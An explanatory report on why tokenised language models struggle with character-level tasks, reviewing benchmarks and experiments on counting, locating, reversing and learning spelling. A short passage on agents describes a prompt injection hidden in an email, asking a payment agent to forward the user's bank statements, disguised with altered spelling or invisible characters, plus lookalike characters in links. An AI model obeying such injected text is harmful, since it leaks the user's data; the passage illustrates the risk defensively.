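# Character-level perception limits of tokenised language models and their reliability for agent safety

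## How does a language model receive text, and what is lost on the way?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. For most such models, a separate program called the tokeniser first cuts this text into tokens, which are chunks often several characters long, and passes the model one number for each. The model therefore does not receive the individual letters inside a token. As a result, some tasks that are easy for a schoolchild, such as counting the letters in a word or spelling it backwards, have been hard for models that write competent essays and computer programs. This also matters for safety because language models now read email, install software and fill in payment forms on people's behalf, and one wrong character in an address or account number can send money or data to a stranger.

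### From the screen to the model

The question "How many R's are in strawberry?" has 31 characters, counting the spaces. A computer stores each character as a code point, the number that the Unicode standard assigns to it, such as 114 for a lowercase r and 82 for a capital R. The font supplies a shape only when the text is displayed. Two characters with different code points can therefore look the same, as the Latin a (97) and the Cyrillic а (1072) do in most fonts. Some code points have no visible shape. Version 15.1 of the standard has 149,813 characters in 161 scripts, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), the written version of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

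To store or send the text, software turns the code points into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The usual scheme, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and up to four for other characters. One sample paragraph in the lecture, full of decorative letters and emoji, has 533 code points and takes 608 bytes. The bytes still contain the full spelling, so a program can count the lowercase r's in "strawberry" by counting how often 114 occurs.

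The tokeniser then turns the whole question into numbers. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight numbers it produces for GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024: 5299 for "How", 1991 for "many", 460 for "R", 885 for the apostrophe and s, 553 for "are", 306 for "in", 101830 for "strawberry" and 30 for the question mark. Each space belongs to the token of the word that follows it. The ten letters of "strawberry" become the single number 101830.

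Inside the model, each token number is an index into a large table. The number only identifies a row, which holds the token's embedding, a list of hundreds to thousands of numbers that represents the token in the model (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Training sets these values, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar rows, so "cat" lies closer to "dog" than to "democracy". No step in this procedure writes the letters c, a, t into the row for "cat", so any information the row holds about them comes from training.

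A language model produces text by reversing the input process. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes current models as probability distributions over strings of tokens rather than characters. The model produces token numbers, and a decoding step turns them back into text. When a model copies an account number, it generates tokens one at a time, and the digits appear only after decoding.

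### A tokeniser built by hand

The chunks come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a procedure that has little to do with language. It began as a data compression method in 1994, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, BPE is the most popular method in the widely used Transformers library, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 use it. BPE starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

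Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* gives a toy example in which the training text consists of "hug" ten times, "pug" five times, "pun" twelve times, "bun" four times and "hugs" five times. The starting vocabulary has seven symbols, b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u-g is the most frequent, occurring 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 times across "hug", "pug" and "hugs", so it becomes the first new symbol. The next most frequent pairs are p-u with 17 occurrences, u-n with 16 and h-u with 15.

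| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | h-u-g, p-u-g, p-u-n, b-u-n, h-u-g-s |
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h-ug, p-ug, p-u-n, b-u-n, h-ug-s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h-ug, p-ug, p-un, b-un, h-ug-s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p-ug, p-un, b-un, hug-s |

The counts change as the merges proceed. The pair p-u is the second most frequent at the start, but once the u in "pug" has been merged into "ug", only the twelve instances in "pun" remain, and u-n overtakes it.

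If training stops here, the tokeniser has ten symbols, which we can number from zero: b is 0, g is 1, h is 2, n is 3, p is 4, s is 5, u is 6, "ug" is 7, "un" is 8 and "hug" is 9. To encode a word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "bug" never occurred in the training text, but it can still be encoded. The first merge joins u and g, the other two merges don't apply, and the result is 0, 7. The word "hugs" becomes 9, 5. Both words contain a u followed by a g, but their encodings share no numbers, and neither contains 6 for u or 1 for g.

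The tokeniser always applies its merges in the same order, so the same text always gives the same sequence. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequence the text's canonical tokenisation. The sequence 0, 6, 1 would also spell "bug", but this tokeniser never produces it.

Real tokenisers differ from the toy mainly in scale. They usually start from the 256 possible bytes, so they can represent any character in any script. Many also split the text at spaces and punctuation before merging, so that "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" don't each take up a place in the vocabulary. OpenAI's vocabularies grew from 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to 100,256 for GPT-4 and 199,997 for GPT-4o, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026).

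The tokeniser is also separate from the model. Developers train it first, sometimes on a different collection of text, and then run the model's training data through it. Karpathy and Turgutlu point out that developers can then discard the raw text and keep only the token numbers. A model trained this way has only ever received token numbers as input.

### Three numbers and three r's

The standard illustration is the word "strawberry" on its own, with no space before it. Datta (2025), in *Why Models Can't Count 'r's in Strawberry*, ran it through cl100k_base, the tokeniser of GPT-4, and printed the result: "str" with the number 496, "aw" with 675 and "berry" with 15717. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) reports the same cut and the same numbers from OpenAI's own visualisation tool. (The cut belongs to this tokeniser and to the bare word. Other tokenisers divide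 it differently, and in the GPT-4o example above, after a space, the word was a single token.)

There is one r in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry", so anyone who can look up the three chunks can find the total. But the token numbers 496, 675 and 15717 do not contain those counts in any form. BPE gives each new symbol the next free number, so a token's number reflects roughly when its merge happened and does not encode its letters. The letter r on its own has the number 81 in this vocabulary, which differs from its code point, 114, and does not occur in the sequence.

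Decoding the three numbers gives back "strawberry" exactly, so the numbers themselves lose no information. But the decoder uses a vocabulary file that lists 15717 next to the letters b, e, r, r, y, and the model does not have this file. From its training text, the model may learn a great deal about how token 15717 is used, such as which tokens it tends to appear with. It may even learn how the token is spelled, if the spelling appears there often enough.

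### Absent from the input, or unknown to the model?

Popular explanations tend to conflate two claims. The first is that the spelling of a multi-character token is absent from the model's input. The second is that the model does not know the spelling, meaning it cannot produce or use it when a task requires it. Only the first claim follows from how tokenisers work. Karpathy and Turgutlu conflate the two when they open with the question "Why can't LLM spell words?" and answer it with "Tokenization."

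A reader of the LessWrong essay compared the model to a person asked aloud how to spell "strawberry", who hears no letters but can answer because they learned the spelling earlier. The same reader showed that gpt-3.5-turbo, by then an old OpenAI model, counted the r's correctly when given explicit instructions on how to do it. The essay's author had first written that a model could succeed only by having memorised that token 101830 has three r's, but later withdrew this as too strong. The revised claim is that a model could reach the right answer from several things it might have memorised, but cannot count the characters in its input. That seems right. The introduction to *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of character-level tasks, likewise explains that models have no direct access to the characters in their tokens and can only infer them from what they meet in training.

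Later results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim about knowledge. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, although they still received "strawberry" as tokens. The paper also shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini giving wrong answers after small changes to the question, such as adding an extra r to "strawberry" or replacing it with a made-up word. It presents further screenshots as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. These few examples were hand-picked, and the models have since had successors, so the examples don't establish an error rate. They do show that a correct answer about one famous word is poor evidence of a general ability to spell.

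A wrong answer does not show that tokenisation is to blame, because a model might have the spelling of a word and still miscount its letters, as people do with long words. *CharBench* (2025), another benchmark, calls the tokenisation explanation a "common conjecture" and tests it.

### Why use tokens at all

Despite the trouble tokens cause, developers have reasons not to feed models characters directly. Unicode code points would be an awkward vocabulary because there are about 150,000 of them and the standard keeps changing. Bytes are more attractive, since 256 symbols cover everything, but they make the input longer. The LessWrong essay gives an average of four characters per token, so a passage of English that takes 1,000 tokens would take roughly 4,000 bytes.

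Longer sequences require more computation. The model's attention mechanism relates each position in a text to the earlier ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so four times as many positions means about sixteen times as many pairs. The other computations grow in proportion to the length, so the total computation for the same text increases between fourfold and sixteenfold. The model can also take in only a limited number of positions at once, and that limit would cover a quarter as much writing. Sennrich and colleagues had already noted that, in translation systems, longer sequences also increase the distance over which a network has to carry information.

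Using whole words as tokens would make sequences even shorter, but no list of words is complete. In a sample of 100 rare words from German training data, Sennrich and colleagues counted 56 compounds and 21 names, and people coin both all the time. BPE compromises by keeping each frequent word as one token and splitting rare words into smaller pieces that appear elsewhere in the training data. This trade-off suits ordinary prose, since tasks such as summarising a letter seldom depend on individual characters.

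Tokenisation is a worse trade-off for strings in which every character matters. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, treats 127 as one token but splits 677 and 804 into two each, because its splits depend on which digit sequences were frequent in its training text. Newer tokenisers often split numbers into groups of a fixed length, which has helped with arithmetic, but web addresses, file names and passwords are not split as regularly.

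### An agent reads an email

Such strings are routine input for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment interface. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in her inbox and pay it. The agent opens the email, finds the amount, the account number and a link to a payment page, and makes the transfer.

The email is untrusted text, meaning that neither she nor the company that operates the agent wrote or checked it. The account number and the link are identifiers, strings that are useful only if they match exactly. If the agent gets one digit wrong, the payment fails or goes to someone else. If the link contains a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, it looks right to her but leads to a different website. An agent can understand that the email is about a repaired boiler and still get either identifier wrong.

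The email might also contain a sentence asking the agent to forward her recent bank statements to an outside address. An instruction placed in untrusted text so that an agent will follow it is called a prompt injection. Her request and the attacker's sentence both reach the model as token numbers in one sequence, and the agent's training largely determines whether it treats the sentence as information about the email or as an order. The attacker may also disguise the sentence with altered spelling or invisible characters so that a filter searching for suspicious words misses it. The agent has to reproduce every digit of the account number to pay the plumber, but it can follow the injected instruction even if the model recovers only the gist.

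## Which character-level tasks do models get wrong, and is tokenisation the cause?

Counting the r's in "strawberry" is the best-known character-level task, but it is one of the easier ones. Language models make more mistakes when locating a letter in a word, and some fail every time at writing a word backwards. These tasks require different knowledge of a word, so how much tokenisation contributes to the errors also varies by task.

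### What each task requires

To count the r's in "strawberry", a model needs to know which letters the word contains and how often each occurs, but not their order. To find the position of the first r, it also needs the order. To spell the word out, it needs the complete sequence of letters. To edit the word, it needs the sequence and must apply a change to it. For example, replacing every r with an l gives "stlawbelly", a string that was probably not in the model's training data.

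Benchmarks have covered character-level tasks since 2022. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) lists LMentry, which asks for a word's first or last letter; *CUTE*, which adds spelling and editing; and CWUM, which has fifteen tasks on characters and words. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) summarises the earlier results as showing that models can spell but struggle with most tasks that manipulate characters.

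Reversal is the hardest of these for a system that works on tokens. Reversing the order of GPT-4's three tokens for "strawberry" ("str", "aw" and "berry") gives "berryawstr". The right answer is "yrrebwarts", which contains none of those tokens. To produce it, a model has to recover each token's spelling and write the letters from last to first.

Missing information about letters is only part of the difficulty. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* compares an ordinary model with one whose embeddings include extra information about the letters in each token and their positions. The second model counted letters better, so it could evidently use the extra information, but both models scored 0% on 100 reversal questions. They consistently wrote the word forwards, giving "wheat" where the answer was "taehw". The paper attributes this to a lack of algorithmic reasoning, which is plausible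 because the models had to answer on a single line, with no room for intermediate steps.

### Counting letters and finding them

The largest of these tests is *CharBench*, by Omri Uzan and Yuval Pinter. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a public text collection, with equal numbers of each length, and wrote four kinds of question that a one-line program can answer.

| Task | Example | Answer | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
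|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi" | 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" | 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first position, counting from 0 | e in "cheese" | 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last position, counting from 0 | n in "cinnamon" | 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, two Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B. All date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompt told them to reply with only the final number. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model performs when it can work through the problem before answering.

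The 77.3% for letter counting is also less impressive than it looks. Seven of the eight different letters in "strawberry" occur exactly once, so always answering "one" would give the right count for seven of them. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models internally represent spelling, controls for such guessing by comparing its results with simple predictors that use only facts such as the word's length and its set of letters. *CharBench* reports no such baseline. Mistral-7B beat the ten times larger Llama-3.3-70B at letter counting, by 71.7% to 61.9%, which may be partly because its default guesses happened to be right.

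Guessing works less well on the position tasks, where a random choice would be right about 16% of the time on strings of these lengths. Mistral-7B scored 15.9% on last positions. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 20.7%, although it got 79.1% of the letter counts right.

Uzan and Pinter then measured how accuracy correlates with different properties of a word. Correlations run from −1 to 1. A negative value means that accuracy falls as the property grows, and a value near 0 means that the two are barely related. For letter counting, the average correlation was −0.31 with the number of times the letter appears and −0.21 with word length, but only −0.05 with the number of tokens. For counting how many different letters a word contains, the correlation was −0.38 with word length and −0.14 with the number of tokens. This suggests that long words and repeated letters make counting harder, and that the number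 of tokens matters much less.

GPT-4o tended to be less accurate at locating a letter when the token containing it was longer. The correlation between token length and accuracy was −0.25 for first positions and −0.26 for last positions, stronger than for any other property Uzan and Pinter measured. This may be because locating a letter requires more information about each token than counting does. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model only has to add up the r's in each token. To locate the last r, it has to add the lengths of "str" and "aw", which total five, to the three letters before the last r in "berry", giving eight letters before it. A model may well get the number of r's in "berry" right without getting their exact positions right, and a longer token has more positions to confuse.

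The position result is less general than the summary of *CharBench* implies. Correctness was negatively correlated with token length for all seven models on both position tasks, but token length had the strongest correlation in only four of those fourteen cases. In the weaker models, the letter's position in the word often mattered more. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, found last occurrences much more reliably when they were near the end of the word, which would be expected if it tended to guess the end. Even in GPT-4o, the correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness, so most of the errors have some other explanation.

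### Experiments that moved the token boundaries

Correlations can't show whether tokenisation causes the errors, because long tokens tend to occur in long words. A more direct test keeps the question the same and changes the tokens. Two groups did this in 2024 and reached opposite conclusions.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count one of the letters in random strings of a's and b's. They varied the format of the strings, which changed the tokens but not the correct count. In a plain string, the tokeniser merges neighbouring letters into chunks of two to four. Spaces or commas break up these chunks, although the separator often merges with the letter next to it. Putting each letter in quotation marks, with commas in between, gives every letter its own token. The model either answered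 directly or, as instructed, wrote a running count after each letter. The table gives its accuracy in counting a's.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
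| Each letter quoted | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model kept a running count, putting each letter in its own token raised accuracy on the longest strings from 2% to 56%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also kept a running count, scored 51% on plain strings, 87% with quoted letters and 91% with commas. When GPT-4o mini miscounted the a's in long plain strings, its answer was always too low, as expected if it missed letters inside chunks such as "abaa". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokenisation is crucial to a model's ability to count.

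Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reject tokenisation as the cause. They tested GPT-4o and eight open models on 500 English dictionary words, asking how often a letter occurs, whether a short string is part of the word, how long the word is, and how many different letters it has. They then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in a further test they made the tokeniser split each word into single letters. Neither change noticeably improved the results, and some models did worse. Training Llama 3 on examples of letter counting with worked reasoning raised its accuracy at that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, so the model could do better than its original score without a change of tokeniser.

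*CharBench* criticises both studies for using separators, which make the input longer and less like ordinary text. The objection matters little for Zhang and colleagues' result, because unfamiliar input should lower accuracy and theirs rose. It is more serious for Xu and Ma. A model trained on "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" has rarely seen the word as ten separate tokens, so its failure to benefit from separators could come from a lack of training on such input. Xu and Ma partly answer this by showing that the same models could still tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones when the text was split into letters, with only a minor drop in accuracy. But a reader can misread many letters in a review and still tell whether it is favourable.

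Uzan and Pinter reconcile the two camps by arguing that tokenisation matters for finding a letter but much less for counting it. I think they are right, but this can't be the whole answer, because Zhang and colleagues found that tokenisation had a large effect on counting. The strings tested probably explain much of the difference. A model can learn the spelling of a dictionary word during training, so separating the letters adds little information, but it has had far less chance to learn the spelling of a chunk like "abaa". The instructions also differed. The largest gains in the table came when the model kept a running count, which Xu and Ma did not ask for in their tests of tokenisation.

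More recent evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on English words and random strings of the same lengths. The random strings break into smaller pieces, with 1.9 letters per token against 3.2 for English. If models make mistakes because tokens hide their letters, they should do better on the random strings, even though they have never seen them before. Of the 197 comparisons, 23 showed significantly better results on the random strings, 2 showed significantly better results on the English words, and 172 showed no significant difference.

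Larni and colleagues also report that when models stated the length of an English word without reasoning, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. They take this as support for the tokenisation account, but it seems to me to point at least partly the other way. Letters are most hidden when the model receives the whole word as one number, yet the models got 43 of the 44 such words right. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and the comparison does not control for length.

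### Counting when every letter is visible

Tokenisation can't be responsible for GPT-4o mini's low score on long strings of quoted letters in the table above. Each letter there has its own token, so nothing is hidden, yet the model got only 7.9% of the strings right when it answered directly.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why models miscount long strings. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. Counting one item at a time takes a step for each item, so a long enough string needs more steps than there are layers. Writing down a running count avoids this limit, because each number the model writes becomes part of its input for the next step. By the same reasoning, a ten-letter word should be short enough to count internally, so Zhang and colleagues attribute a large model's failure on "strawberry" to tokenisation.

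Their results also show higher accuracy for rare letters than for common ones throughout, which tokens can't explain. In strings of 80 to 100 letters, again with one token for each letter, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time and e's only 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the embedding of a common letter carries more associations, which interfere with recognising it, but they did not test this.

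*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Fu and colleagues that traced letter-counting errors to difficulty keeping track of repetitions, not to token frequency. Xu and Ma found that accuracy declined once words passed ten letters, while the number of different letters made no clear difference. Dai and Fan designed a test in which a model counts repeated symbols until it fails, to measure how reliably it can follow a procedure without interference from words or token boundaries.

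### Practical tasks and newer models

The benchmark by Hou and colleagues, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, has ten tasks with some practical purpose, unlike counting letters, which few people need a language model to do. The tasks include reconstructing a text from a log of keystrokes, encoding and decoding ciphers, repairing text with wrongly scanned characters, masking digits in card and phone numbers, and reading maps and game boards drawn in characters. The logic of each task is simple, so mistakes should mostly reflect trouble with the characters. Nine models answered 1,700 questions. The table shows results for three of them, with o4-mini at two levels of reasoning effort.

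| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from keystrokes | 0% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Ciphers | 25% | 40% | 14% | 38% |
| Repairing scanned text | 79% | 91% | 20% | 47% |
| Masking numbers | 59% | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Diagonal lines on a game board | 34% | 94% | 42% | 97% |
| Aligned tables | 21% | 36% | 34% | 59% |

The two o4-mini columns show the effect of reasoning more clearly than GPT-4 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. More reasoning effort helped on every task shown, slightly for masking and greatly for the game board. Hou and colleagues observed that the reasoning models often spelled out tokens one character at a time before answering, which uses many more tokens. In a task that asks for every difference between two grids of symbols, GPT-4 used 79 tokens on average and found almost none, while GPT-5 used 6,624 and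 was nearly perfect.

However, longer reasoning didn't always help. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 spent more than 12,000 tokens repeatedly going over a single row of a game board. A 7-billion-parameter model converting biological sequences did best with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse when the researchers made it continue.

GPT-5 got only 40% of the cipher answers exactly right, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct text, on a scale where 1 means identical. So the typical wrong answer was off by only a few characters, though that is still too many for an identifier. It is hard to say how much of this is due to tokenisation. Hou and colleagues show examples in which a model misread a board because several pieces shared a token, but they did not vary the tokens. A cipher also requires the model to apply a rule to each letter, and it can make mistakes there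 even if it reads the letters correctly.

*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published at the AI conference AAAI, tested more than 30 models on 35,927 questions across ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. Three native speakers of each language answered a sample of the questions and averaged 89.2%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came closest with 65.6%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 50.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 49.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 27.4%.

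The average behind that gap combines very different tasks. Zhao and colleagues often use "token" to mean a word or a written character, and several of their tasks have little to do with the letters inside a tokeniser's chunks. In one, the model must recognise a character drawn as a grid of zeros and ones. In another, it must rearrange a sequence so that no item keeps its old neighbour; o3 scored 31.6% on this task and people scored 92.7%. But o3 scored 96.4% at counting how often an item occurs in a text, above the human average of 89.1%.

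Two of the tasks bear more directly on spelling. People scored 98.2% and o3 75.5% at counting the parts of a word or character, such as the letters of an English word or the components of a Chinese character. At restoring text in which lookalike characters had replaced the originals, people scored 85.9% and o3 48.9%. Averaged over all the tasks, o3 did far better in English (86.7%) than in Chinese (69.1%) or Korean (67.8%). Zhao and colleagues blame tokenisers designed for alphabets, but also point to the larger share of English in the training data, and their results can't separate the two causes.

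### With reasoning on and off

Many successors to the models in these two benchmarks let the user switch reasoning on or off. Larni and colleagues compared the two settings in models from 2026. Gemma4-31B performed almost identically either way on four tasks that it had nearly mastered, such as deciding whether a word contains a given letter. Reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no worked examples. With four examples, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%, mostly because the model failed to recognise real palindromes. Larni and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning can hurt performance when a model already does a task well without it.

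The study tested eight open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. I found no comparable results with reasoning on and off for current frontier models, so the palindrome result can't be assumed to hold for them.

Within this range, larger models did much better on short strings. Accuracy at counting a string's characters rose from 69.8% to 88.0% to 95.8% across the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Size hardly helped when Larni and colleagues asked for the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75% of these right with reasoning on and four examples to follow, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. The task combines both difficulties in this section, because the model has to know how many characters each token contains and keep an accurate count through a document of two thousand characters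 or more. Larni and colleagues advise developers to use an ordinary program for such work.

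## Where does a model's knowledge of spelling come from?

Many language models can spell the tokens in their vocabulary, although they don't receive the individual letters as input. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) measured this ability in four open models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B). They tested single tokens of five or more letters, gave each model three examples such as "hello : h e l l o", and counted only perfect spellings as correct. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its test tokens correctly, and Amber 58.9%. The models spelled long tokens almost as accurately as short ones.

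Yet earlier studies had found that models often can't name the letter at a given position in a word. This is puzzling, because a person who can recite "l a n g u a g e" can also find its third letter. An explanation has to cover both how models learn which letters a word contains and why they can use that knowledge to spell the word but often can't use it to pick out a single letter.

### What context reveals about letters

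Writers have no reason to mention the letters of the words they use. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, argue that ordinary text therefore gives a model very little evidence about spelling. They express this as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the sequence of letters in a word, W the word itself, and X the text around it. What the context reveals about the spelling is then

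Î(X; C) = E[ log ( p(x, c) / ( p(x) p(c) ) ) ]

Here p(x, c) is the probability that context x and spelling c occur together, and p(x) p(c) is what that probability would be if they were independent. E is the average over the text, and the hat marks an estimate from data. The result is zero if context and spelling are independent.

A word fully determines its spelling, but Cosma and colleagues claim that context gives a model trained only on tokens almost no information about the letters. They write the first relationship as I(W; C) = H(C) = H(W), where I is the mutual information between the word W and its letters C, and H is the initial uncertainty about either one. They write the second as Î(X; C) ≈ 0, where X is the context.

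Taken literally, the second claim can't be right. The words "she spread butter on her" make "toast" more likely, and therefore the spelling t-o-a-s-t too. Since a spelling determines the word, context reveals at least as much about the spelling as about the word, and language models depend on context revealing a lot about words.

The model lacks a link between token numbers and letters. If someone reassigned the letters behind every token number but left the sequence of numbers unchanged, the model's training data would be exactly the same. This supports a better version of the argument, that token sequences contain almost no evidence about which letters belong to which number, but experiments show that this version is also too strong.

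### Traces of spelling in token sequences

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, altered the training text to find out where a model's knowledge of spelling comes from. They trained nanoGPT, a small language model, on about 13 billion tokens of web text. They also trained a probe, a separate small network, to predict from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. Random guessing would be right half the time.

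They repeated the experiment with two altered texts. In one, they gave each vocabulary item a fixed random spelling, so that "she" might become "wij" everywhere. This preserved grammar and meaning but removed their connection with letters. In the other, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, which left no language in the text.

| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
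|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random spellings | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters throughout | 58.2% | 50.0% |

With whole words as tokens and random spellings, the probe did no better than chance, as the thought experiment about reassigned letters predicts. With real English it reached 61.2%, because spelling is correlated with meaning and grammar. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) notes that about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens behave like adverbs has also learned something about their letters.

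The 58.2% for random letters is more surprising, since that text has no grammar or meaning. The evidence there comes from the tokeniser, because BPE splits a string according to its letters and rarely splits between two letters that it merges early. Neighbouring tokens therefore give weak evidence about each other's letters.

When a word has several tokens, English spelling patterns give further clues to the letters in the later ones. Sato and Sasano built a tokeniser that cuts words every three letters, so that "enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 50.1% on pieces that begin a word and 80.3% on later pieces, where the preceding letters limit what can follow.

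Kaushal and Mahowald identified another source of spelling knowledge, which is that a tokeniser can split the same word in many ways. The GPT tokeniser keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and the misspelling "dicionary" produces different pieces again. They estimated that a long word like this, with its variants and misspellings, has over 200 tokenisations in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of training text. Knowing the letters helps a model treat all of these as the same word.

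One experiment tested whether varied tokenisation teaches a model about letters, using simple word embeddings trained on text in which some words were randomly split into tokens differently. Doing this to 5% of words raised a letter probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, while doing it to half of them lowered the score to 62.3. The gain at 5% is small, but it supports the idea.

Training data may also spell words out explicitly, for example in word lists, and Sato and Sasano could not rule out that their model learned from this. Their model is far smaller than commercial ones, which may rely on these sources in different proportions.

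### Learning letters in an invented language

Cosma and colleagues studied a setting without most of these clues. Each vocabulary contained between 256 and 32,768 random strings of a single length, either four, six or eight letters. They trained a small transformer on 19 tasks using sentences of sixteen random strings. Seven tasks move, remove or replace whole words. The other twelve manipulate letters, for example by reversing the sentence or capitalising every third letter. In English, for example, removing every r from "Strawberries are red and sweet." gives "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet."

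A string that loses a letter is no longer in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into single letters. The model can learn a token's spelling only from many examples of such inputs and outputs.

The model learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, its accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose steeply, and larger vocabularies and longer tokens delayed the rise. Cosma and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected as it gains links one by one. In this case, the links are between tokens and their letters. The theory predicts that the delay grows with √(|V| · K), where |V| is the number of tokens and K is the number of letters in each, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the delay by about 1.41.

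The table shows when models with four-letter tokens began to learn the letter tasks. Cosma and colleagues put this at the training step where accuracy exceeds 0.5%.

| Vocabulary | Parameters | Tokens only | With letter module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | not within 750,000 steps | 110,000 |
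| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

In the two larger models without the module, doubling the vocabulary multiplied the delay by 1.44 and 1.36, close to the prediction.

The evidence that learning happens late is stronger than the evidence that it happens suddenly. Cosma and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every character was right, and an answer of sixteen four-letter strings has 64 letters. If errors were independent, raising the accuracy per letter from 90% to 99% would raise the share of perfect answers from 0.1% to 53%, so steady progress could look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues reply that less strict measures had the same turning points in earlier work. But Sato and Sasano, who tested for one letter at a time, saw nanoGPT improve gradually, from 61.4% at the first checkpoint to 66.7% at the last.

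The module in the last column is a one-layer transformer with about a million parameters that reads the letters of each token. The main model still reads and writes tokens, but can use the module's output at every layer. A 10-million-parameter model with the module began to learn the letter tasks about as early as a 150-million-parameter model without it.

Cosma and colleagues conclude that the module removes the effect of vocabulary size, but in the table a larger vocabulary still causes a delay in two of the three cases. They also trained models on Wikipedia sentences using the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenisers. The ordinary model failed to learn the letter tasks during training, while the one with the module did much better. Whether the module would help a large commercial model as much is unknown.

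### Looking for letters inside the model

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to write out a token's letters from its embedding. It correctly spelled 31.8% of unseen tokens from RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% from GPT-2 Medium and 40.9% from the Arabic model AraBERT, but none from random embeddings. Some of this success came from training the probe on words related to those in the test, such as "diver" when the test included "diving". When they removed these related words from the training data, the scores fell to between 16.5% and 19.5%.

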